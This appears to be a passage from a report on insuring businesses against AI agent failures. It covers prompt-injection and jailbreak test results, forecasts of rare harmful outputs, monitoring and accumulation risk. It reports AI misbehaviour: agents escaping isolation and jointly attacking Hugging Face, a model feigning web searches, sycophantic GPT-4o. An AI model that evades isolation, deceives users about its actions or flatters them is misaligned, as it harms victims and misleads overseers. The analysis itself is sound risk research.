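
Gray Swan has since published results from its own public evaluations, which it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Because the range is so wide, an underwriter who knows only which model is used still has useful evidence about its resistance to attack.

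The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's full safeguards on. Anthropic allowed ten attempts at each scenario, but because successes cluster by scenario, the test is closer to 129 independent trials than to 1,290. By the rule of three, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

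### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare to occur even once in a test of affordable size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast some of them from near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may comply on the five-hundredth try. Each query therefore has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if a single run looks safe. The method has five steps:

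1. Estimate this probability, p, for each test query, either by running the query many times or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line.
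5. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods. In this invented example, a tester runs 1,000 queries:

| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
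| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the queries become ten times rarer. Here, in base 10, it falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the next value is 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.56%. The riskiest query in the test produced the behaviour about once in 1,000 tries, but the riskiest in a million would produce it about once in 18.

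Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

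The team also forecast the chance that at least one query in a large deployment would produce a specific harmful answer, which is closer to what an insurer needs. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of about 20. If an insurer expected losses of $10,000 from such a forecast, an error of that size would mean the true figure was $500 or $200,000. An insurer can use the method to identify failures that are likely to appear at scale, but it is too imprecise to set a premium.

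Jones and colleagues didn't test adaptive attackers or changes in how people use a model, and they looked only at deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The forecast also depends on just ten queries, so a different sample can change it a good deal.

### What later forecasting work found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method works only if the scores stay close to a straight line beyond the range of the test and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. For example, a travel agent's test might contain no messages in a language that one customer in 50,000 uses. If the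 guardrails fail in that language, scores from the other conversations won't reveal it.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models riskier. The retailer can't use this remedy because it only rents its model, but a provider could.

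*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts from an experiment with 309 queries, each reworded 25 times. The researchers used 30% of these to predict risk among the other 70%, so the forecast covered only about twice as many queries as the sample behind it, and many were probably rewordings of queries in that sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to grade such forecasts that can penalise errors in one direction more heavily, which an insurer could use to favour methods that seldom underestimate risk.

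OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a different method for failures that are common enough to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After the release, they compared this forecast with the actual rates. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

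Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they believe they can reduce. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the same rates as the previous model, though they did better where rates changed substantially.

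The researchers acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Their study also excluded ChatGPT's enterprise customers and the service through which businesses build products on OpenAI's models, so its main results don't cover the deployments an insurer is most likely to be asked about.

### Detecting bad inputs or denying dangerous powers

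Permission limits don't depend on recognising an attack. The "rule of two", for example, allows an agent at most two of three abilities at once: reading strangers' messages, seeing private data and taking important actions. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act on a user's behalf. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a Microsoft design called FIDES, which controls where information can flow inside an agent to rule out prompt injection. CaMeL does the same for some attacks.

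Suppose a stolen customer database would cost the retailer's insurer $2 million, and each attack on the agent has a one in 100,000 chance of getting past its filter. With 1,000 independent attacks a year, the chance of a theft is about 1%, and the expected loss is $20,000. With 100,000 attacks, the chance rises to 63% and the expected loss to about $1.3 million.

Now suppose the retailer's software lets the agent read only the account of the customer who is logged in. An attacker who fools the agent sees only his own orders, however often he tries. The main remaining danger is that someone has set up the restriction wrongly. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, the expected loss is at most $10,000, and extra attacks can't raise it.

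An insurer might therefore assume that a filter reduces the probability of a loss modestly and temporarily, and test it often. It could give a larger and more lasting discount for restricted permissions, or offer a higher policy limit, as long as the policyholder doesn't change the permissions without telling the insurer. Human approval deserves less credit than restrictions enforced by software, because employees may approve requests without reading them.

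The discount should apply only to the losses that a limit prevents. An agent that obeys the rule of two can still invent a refund policy. It can also damage records if it reads strangers' messages and is allowed to change the database, even if it sees no private data. Limits also make an agent less useful to the retailer, for example if it can't issue refunds.

Businesses can also combine filters, but the benefit depends on how often the filters miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If half the attacks that get past one also get past the other, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. Anthropic says its incoming and outgoing filters fail independently because they act at different points. Its browser results cover both filters together, so they don't show whether that is true.

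Chen goes further and prices each action before the agent takes it. The software estimates how much money the insurer should hold in reserve against the action, compared with a safer alternative, and allows the action only if that amount fits within the remaining budget. When three models worked on a real database under this system, a low budget prevented all losses, but a low budget also blocks much of the useful work. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' risky actions varied 22-fold across four settings, so an insurer couldn't use the same budget for every business. The estimated losses are also assumptions that nobody has compared with claims.

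### How test results expire

A model update can make a model more vulnerable to attack. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resistance to known prompt injections, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, so the share of attacks that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in tests of coding agents. An update can also make a model safer. In the coding tests in Anthropic's latest system card, 7.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, so an insurer that still based its price on the older result would overcharge.

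Even changing a model's settings can make attacks more likely to succeed. Attacks on Opus 4.8 as a coding agent succeeded 17.4% of the time with extended reasoning turned off, more than twice as often as with it on. A business that turned it off to save money would have lost much of its protection even though it was still using the same model.

Giving a model new tools also gives attackers new ways to exploit it. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If a policyholder gives its coding agent control of a computer screen, the result from the coding environment no longer applies.

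Test results can also become outdated even when the policyholder changes nothing. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes in how people used ChatGPT, though OpenAI also adjusted the model's instructions during that time.

### Retesting on a schedule

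AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests, which limit how long a change can go unnoticed. Suppose an update triples the travel company's rate of costly errors, from 0.5% to 1.5%. With quarterly tests, the insurer will notice after about six weeks on average. By then the agent will have handled about 62,500 conversations and made 625 extra errors, which lead to 31 claims and cost about $62,500. With yearly tests, the average delay is six months and the cost is $250,000.

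Testing quarterly instead of yearly adds three reviews a year. If each covers 1,000 conversations at five minutes per conversation, the extra reviews take 250 hours and cost $12,500 at $50 an hour. They save about $187,500 if an update introduces a fault in the guardrail, assuming someone fixes the fault as soon as a test finds it. The extra reviews are therefore worth the money if the chance of such an update is more than about one in 15 a year.

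Testing after every change would catch problems sooner than testing on a fixed schedule. The policyholder knows when it adds a tool or rewrites the agent's instructions, so the insurer could require notice of both. But a provider may adjust a hosted model without telling anyone, so some scheduled tests would still be necessary.

### Continuous monitoring

Software can also monitor the agent continuously. An article on Mondaq by the law firm Browne Jacobson describes this monitoring as a possible substitute for missing claims history. An insurer could track error rates, how often guardrails block something, how often employees overrule the agent, and whether its behaviour is drifting. The insurer would also get a log of what the agent did and which version was running.

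Monitoring can reduce the danger of repeated attacks, because failed attempts leave traces. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the monitor notices 5% of failed attempts, after which the business blocks the attacker. The attacker then has about a 2% chance of succeeding before being blocked, compared with 63% over 1,000 unmonitored attempts. But if he can return with 50 new accounts, his chance rises back to about 63%. The business would also need to make new accounts hard to get.

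False alarms make monitoring expensive. Suppose 0.1% of the travel company's 500,000 conversations a year contain a costly error, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. Employees would have to check about 5,450 alerts a year to find 450 real errors, which would take around 450 hours at five minutes per alert. If they stop reading carefully, they may miss the real errors among the alerts.

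It can also cause disputes. Browne Jacobson expects arguments over gaps in the logs, slow responses to alerts, and problems that the data had revealed before a claim. A policyholder might reasonably worry that the insurer will search a year of logs for a reason not to pay. The policy should state who reads the alerts, how quickly the business must respond, and what happens if it doesn't.

The law firm suggests that insurers may eventually treat monitoring as a minimum requirement and offer businesses without it higher deductibles, lower limits or no cover. Some applicants will have the data anyway, because Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. These duties take effect in phases, and their details remain uncertain.

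### Usage data from providers

Model providers could supply some of this data instead, as Trout and colleagues suggest, and the retailer would not have to install anything.

Customers' conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, so providers can't simply give them to insurers. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. An insurer could accept similar totals for each policyholder, with the policyholder's consent. Totals are enough to detect a rise in blocked requests, but not to check whether those requests were attacks. Providers also have an incentive to make their models look safe, so an insurer should be able to audit a sample.

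Outsiders can partly replace private data with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The loss of accuracy was modest for the chat products they studied, but they didn't test whether it would also be modest for agents that use tools.

No study appears to show that monitoring or provider data reduces claims, but a large insurer could test monitoring with an experiment. It could install monitoring for a random half of the 1,000 retailers it insures in January and for the rest in July, then compare the two groups' claims for the first six months. The unmonitored group should have about 50 claims. If monitoring halves claims, the monitored group will have about 25, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If monitoring reduces claims by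 only a fifth, to 40, the insurer would need several times as many retailers to distinguish the effect from chance.

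## How one fault can reach many policyholders

Monitoring can show an insurer that a retailer's agent has begun to make expensive mistakes, but not whether the cause is the retailer's own settings or something that a thousand other retailers also use. The insurer pays a few claims for a fault in one retailer's settings, but if the cause is shared, it may pay similar claims under every policy at about the same time.

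### Three kinds of accumulation

Trout and colleagues sort accumulation risk by how a loss spreads. One way is through a single point of failure, when a component that many businesses depend on fails. For example, in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and estimates of US losses run to tens of billions of dollars.

A common trigger can also harm separate systems, and Trout and colleagues call this correlation. American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed legal doctrine in ways that insurers hadn't predicted. Businesses with no supplier in common could still face higher claims because they were all subject to the same law.

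Losses can also arise when systems interact, even if none is faulty. Suppose ten retailers use pricing agents from ten different developers, and each agent sets its price 1% below the lowest rival's. After about 70 cuts, the price has halved, even though every agent has followed its instructions. Trout and colleagues call this systemic risk.

An insurer can tell the three apart by asking whether a different supplier would have prevented the loss. Businesses that used another security product escaped the CrowdStrike failure. Changing suppliers wouldn't have protected anyone from the legal changes of the 1980s, and replacing one pricing agent with another that follows the same rule wouldn't stop the price from falling.

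### Where a shared fault could start

Trout and colleagues list six sources of accumulation:

| Source | Kind | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Single point of failure | An update makes a popular model behave worse |
| Cloud companies | Single point of failure | One of the three companies that supply about 60% of cloud services has an outage |
| Shared applications and tools | Single point of failure | A bug in a popular product affects every customer's agent |
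| Common weaknesses | Common trigger | One attack works on many companies' models |
| Changes in law | Common trigger | A court makes businesses liable for errors they could previously disclaim |
| Interacting agents | Interaction | Agents react to one another's outputs and amplify a mistake |

Shared applications have already come close to causing such losses. Researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, that could have leaked customer records and affected every agent built with it. Security researchers, not criminals, found most of the documented flaws of this kind.

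Attacks on shared weaknesses include poisoned training data, prompts that defeat many models' safeguards, and malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. So far, these attacks exist only as demonstrations. The categories overlap, since a self-copying instruction exploits a shared weakness but spreads through interaction between agents.

A change in the law can raise losses even if no agent behaves differently. If a court ruling raised the share of costly errors that lead to claims from 5% to 20%, claims would quadruple for every policyholder in that court's jurisdiction. Testing the policyholders' agents would not help an insurer predict this increase.

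Interaction between AI agents is the least understood way for one fault to reach many policyholders. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results on social media. Bing then retrieved those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than 50 people in the world work full-time on failures that arise between agents.

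### What the 80% figure counts

Trout and colleagues write in their summary that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Later they use the same figure for the providers' share of the enterprise market for API access to models. An API is the connection through which a company's software sends requests to a model. Both passages cite the same report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), but market share and share of deployments are different measures.

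AIgazine gives Anthropic about 40% of enterprise use in 2025, ahead of OpenAI and Google. In an earlier update, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share at 32%. That update covered larger American companies and financially successful AI start-ups, and left out consumer products, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Dataconomy notes that Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, found a very different split in its own data:

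| Source | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 77% |
| AIgazine, 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 55% | 7% | 13% | 76% |

The sources roughly agree on the three companies' combined share, so the claim that they dominate is sound. But a fault will usually start at one provider, so an insurer needs to know the largest single share. Estimates of that share range from 32% to 55%, and the sources disagree on which provider has it.

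A model's share of use can also differ from its share of policies. Suppose ten of an insurer's 1,000 retailers run many agents on one model and account for half of all use, while the other 990 use a second model lightly. Each model accounts for half of use, but a fault in the second would reach 99 times as many policyholders. Many businesses also buy finished products instead of model access. Menlo Ventures estimates that $19 billion of the $37 billion companies spent on generative AI in 2025 went on user-facing products and software. A retailer that buys such a product may not know which model the product runs on, so it can't tell its insurer.

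### Lost service and wrong behaviour

A shared model can stop working, or it can keep running but behave badly. Insurers should treat these two failures separately because they lead to different claims.

If a model stops working, a business that relies on it notices almost at once. The business loses sales or pays employees to do the agent's work, and may claim under contingent business interruption insurance, which covers losses from a supplier's failure. The loss grows each day until the service returns or the business switches to another model.

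If a model behaves badly, the agent built on it keeps answering customers, and nobody may notice for weeks. The resulting claims come from third parties, perhaps years later, and fall under liability policies. A backup model won't help until someone realises the main one is at fault.

### A week of flattery

In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable. Many users found the model sycophantic, and it sometimes reinforced delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. Trout and colleagues point out that the change in behaviour was more or less intentional, so a check for accidental faults might have missed it.

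No estimate of the insured loss seems to exist, but the travel company gives an idea of the scale. Suppose its agent becomes over-agreeable and grants refunds it shouldn't, tripling its rate of costly errors, as in the earlier example of a faulty update. One week of extra claims would cost about $10,000, or about $10 million across 1,000 similar companies. If nobody noticed the fault for a year, the total across those companies would be about $500 million.

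That calculation assumes every company received the update. A business that had set its agent to use an earlier version of the model would have been unaffected. The calculation also leaves out injuries, where a few cases can cost more than thousands of bad refunds. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful-death suits over AI to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. OpenAI could withdraw the update, but that wouldn't undo harm it had already caused.

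### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter.

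CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans.

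Anthropic said in a statement quoted by DW that it understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, the company objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The suspension reportedly lasted about 18 days. If the travel company's agent had depended on Fable with no substitute, employees would have had to handle nearly 25,000 conversations. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, that would have cost about $103,000. Switching models within a day would have kept the cost under $6,000. An insurer might have paid none of it, because interruption cover often starts only after a waiting period and may exclude losses caused by government orders.

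The insured losses were probably small, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would have done more damage.

The case also shows how one event can belong to two categories. Anthropic was the single point of failure, but a government order can become a common trigger if officials send it to several providers. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a business waiting for a new model couldn't have got one by changing providers, though it could still have used an older model.

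### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack is a real example of failure through interaction. Testing each agent alone wouldn't have shown what hundreds of them would do once they could communicate. Because the agents influenced one another, counting them as 700 independent failures would also be wrong when estimating how often agents attack other companies.

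For insurers, though, the incident was not a large accumulation, because one developer ran all the agents and one company was the main victim. The likely claims were for Hugging Face's investigation and repairs and for any liability OpenAI had. The loss could have spread much further if the agents had altered the models that other businesses download from Hugging Face. An interaction failure at one developer would then have made Hugging Face a single point of failure for its users.

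### Is model concentration insurable?

Leung and colleagues judge the concentration of AI products on a few foundation models against their six criteria for an insurable risk:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Businesses don't choose when a model fails |
| Probability and severity can be assessed | Partly met | Providers publish reports on past incidents, but there are few |
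| Losses are independent | Fails | One fault affects every business that uses the model |
| Maximum loss has a bound | Fails | The number of affected businesses is large and growing |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Fails | Covering the worst case would cost more than buyers would pay |
| No intent or moral hazard | Met | Policyholders don't control the provider |

In their discussion they treat only independence and the premium as binding constraints.

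Leung and colleagues' verdict on independence is hard to dispute, but their verdict on maximum loss is weaker because every policy has a limit. If 1,000 retailers each have $1 million of cover, the insurer can't pay more than $1 billion, plus legal costs where the policy pays those on top. Leung and colleagues say they count cover limits under this criterion, and they accept that limits bound the losses from hallucinations. Limits should bound the losses from a shared fault in the same way.

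Their conclusion makes more sense for the economy as a whole, where losses don't stop at policy limits, and for silent cover. An insurer with 100,000 ordinary liability policies of $1 million each may not know which policyholders use the faulty model. It can be sure only that it will pay no more than $100 billion, a limit too high to be useful.

Limits also affect whether buyer and insurer can agree on a premium. The earlier pool of 1,000 retailers with a shared fault could lose $500 million in a bad year. If the insurer holds that much capital and its investors want 8% a year, the capital adds $40,000 per retailer to the $10,000 expected loss. Few retailers would pay $50,000 for cover that would cost $14,000 if claims were independent.

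Suppose the policy pays at most $50,000 per retailer for a shared fault. The insurer then needs to hold $50 million, which costs $4,000 per retailer, and the expected loss falls to $1,000 per retailer. Many retailers might pay a $5,000 premium to cover both, but in the bad year each would have to bear $450,000 of its own loss. The risk is therefore partly insurable, and the disagreement is over how much of it insurers can cover.

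Leung and colleagues expect the market to move in this direction, with lower limits for shared failures, exclusions for failures at a provider, or experiments with captives before any government scheme. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money when a specified disaster happens, would first need an agreed trigger. An outage is easy to define but may not match insured losses, and wrong behaviour has no measure comparable to a hurricane's wind speed.

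They also say that concentration would be a smaller problem than they think if a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The GPT-4o update and the Fable suspension don't settle this, because neither appears to have caused widespread insured losses.

### Reasons to expect small losses for now

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter thinks that AI alone does not create the usual single point of failure. Trout and colleagues worry more about concentration, but for similar reasons they think accumulation is manageable for now. Most deployments are narrow and the market is young, so they think one failure is unlikely to cascade through a large portfolio.

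Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a failure at one provider may not reach all its customers. The first is that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. The Fable suspension supports this, since the other Claude models stayed available. The second is that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, though they cite no source for this claim.

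Backups work best when only a few businesses need them. If a provider with 40% of the market went down and all its customers switched, the remaining providers would have to handle two-thirds more traffic, and some might fail under the load. The backup may also run on the same company's cloud as the main model. An insurer that prices the policy from tests of the main model alone won't know how often the agent makes mistakes with the backup, so it should test both.

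Quick repairs are another reason for optimism. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden fault has less time to cause harm than asbestos did, where claims emerged decades after exposure. But each rebuild can add a new fault, and repairs depend on someone noticing the problem. A week of obvious flattery is easier to notice than a small rise in wrong refunds.

Insurers currently keep accumulation manageable with low limits and exclusions. These protect insurers by leaving losses with policyholders, and they work only in policies that contain them. Most exposure to AI is probably in silent cover, which may have no AI exclusion and whose limits were set without AI in mind. Accumulation could therefore be manageable in the small market for AI policies but still be a problem in ordinary policies.

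### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues think the most workable way to control accumulation today is to exclude failures of the underlying foundation model. The exclusion could apply to outages, hallucinations or defects that originate with the provider. The policyholder would still be covered for mistakes in its own instructions, tools and data.

An outage exclusion is fairly easy to apply because the provider's records show when the service was down. Excluding wrong answers is much harder because they can have several causes. Suppose the retailer's agent promises a customer a 90-day refund period when the policy allows 30. The model might have made up the figure, the retailer might have left an old policy document in the agent's files, or the agent might have been instructed to please customers at any cost.

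To find out what caused the error, a claims adjuster would need the exact conversation, the model version, the agent's instructions and a record of every document and tool it used. An investigator could then send the same request to the model without the retailer's software, check the documents, and see whether the instructions contributed to the error. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work, but they want the records to be available for those that are.

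Even good logs may not show whether the model or the deployment caused the mistake. Models can give different answers to the same request, so the bare model might make the mistake in three runs out of 100 and the retailer's agent in nine. Both the model and the deployment would then have contributed, and the policy would need a rule for shared causes. The provider may also have withdrawn the model before the claim arrives, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If a malicious web page misled the agent, the page's owner may have changed or deleted it.

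Missing logs are likely to hurt the insurer more than the policyholder. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and without evidence of where the error started, it may have to pay. It could then face claims from a thousand retailers for a fault it thought it had excluded. Retailers have little reason to keep records that the insurer could use to deny their claims. An insurer that wants to use the exclusion should therefore make logging a condition of the policy and check during the year that the logs exist.

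A broad exclusion can also remove most of what the buyer is paying for. The foundation model produces every answer the agent gives, so an insurer could attribute almost any hallucination to the model. Yet hallucinations are among the main risks that AI liability policies are sold to cover. A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same fault affects many businesses within a set period. The adjuster wouldn't have to divide the blame between the model and its deployment, but would need evidence from other businesses, some of them insured by competitors.

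Insurers also have to decide when several claims count as one. Policies usually contain aggregation clauses, which combine related claims into a single loss. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Suppose one fault causes ten claims of $50,000 against the retailer, whose policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit per loss. The insurer pays $400,000 if the claims count as ten losses, but $250,000 if they count as one.

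The result reverses with a higher limit. If the policy paid up to $1 million per loss, treating the claims as one would cost the insurer $490,000, because the retailer would pay the deductible only once. Courts often look at whether events were close in time and place, but this helps little when one model gives the same wrong answer in ten cities over three months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies name the connecting cause, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

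## How correlated failures could be measured

A policy can specify whether ten claims from one fault count as one loss or ten, but the insurer still has to estimate how many policyholders a fault would hit and how often such faults occur. It could build that estimate in four steps:

| Step | Question | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | Do different models make the same mistakes? | Several studies, mostly with multiple-choice questions |
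| Compare deployments | Do different deployments of one model fail together? | Apparently no published experiment |
| Map exposure | How many policies depend on each model, cloud and tool? | Established for cloud services in cyber insurance, but not for AI agents |
| Model the portfolio | How bad is a bad year? | The mathematics exists, but the inputs are mostly guesses |

### Shared errors between models

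The simplest measure of shared error is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. Both models are wrong on 80 questions, and on 48 of those they choose the same option, so their agreement when both are wrong is 60%. If they picked among the wrong options at random, it would be about 33%.

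*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

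This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question, which an insurer needs to know. If Models A and B made errors independently, both would be wrong on only about 30 questions (20% × 15% × 1,000) instead of 80. This overlap matters even when their wrong answers differ, because two retailers whose agents invent different refund policies can both face claims.

An older measure, error consistency, captures this overlap. It takes the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and compares it with the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

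error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

For Models A and B, the observed share is 81% and the expected share is 71%, which gives a score of 0.34. Independent models would score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together would score 1.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) adapts this formula into a measure called CAPA, which treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA is 0.28 for Models A and B. It can also use the probability a model assigns to each option instead of just its top choice. If one model puts 51% on an option and another puts 49% on it, their top choices may differ even though they behave almost identically. A deployed agent often picks its words at random according to such probabilities, so either model could give either answer.

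Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models' mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of this trend. Better models may therefore cause fewer claims but share a larger proportion of their failures. However, CAPA is less suitable than error consistency for estimating an insurer's losses, because two different wrong answers can both be expensive.

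### How much the results depend on the task

Recent work confirms that frontier models share errors, but the amount varies widely. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 passages of financial text. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate and made 43 different errors between them, 27 of which they shared, so each made 35 errors. If their errors were independent, they would share only two or three. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages rather than a common weakness.

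*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when predicting the answers to 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, even though a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. An insurer therefore can't use one correlation between two providers for every kind of policy.

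Changing providers may not reduce correlated failures as much as it seems. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This part was more strongly correlated among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation. With only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a small effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

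It also matters to insurers whether the correction for chance accounts for wrong answers so tempting that unrelated models will choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for such answers in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer, and then measured how far the pair's agreement exceeded that estimate.

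This correction helps find pairs of models that are unusually alike, which makes it useful for choosing a backup model. But if nearly all models choose the same wrong refund rule because they trained on the same web pages, the correction treats much of that agreement as chance. The insurer still gets the claims, so uncorrected overlap is the better guide to the size of a loss.

Tieman and Markou also found a way to look for such backups that takes little computing. They compressed two models' answers together, as in a zip file, to see how many text patterns the answers shared. After they adjusted for the mix of characters, roughly the fifth of pairs with the least similar text had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The relationship was weak for individual pairs, and even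 the least similar pairs agreed more often than expected by chance.

All these measures compare models two at a time. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, instead counted the questions that every model in a pool got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. Multiple-choice tests may hide such failures, since with enough models at least one will guess correctly. On a multiple-choice science test, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten. The version without options is closer to insured work, because an AI customer-service agent writes its own answers. Faulty answer keys, which make every model look wrong, could account for some of the shared failures.

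### An experiment across deployments

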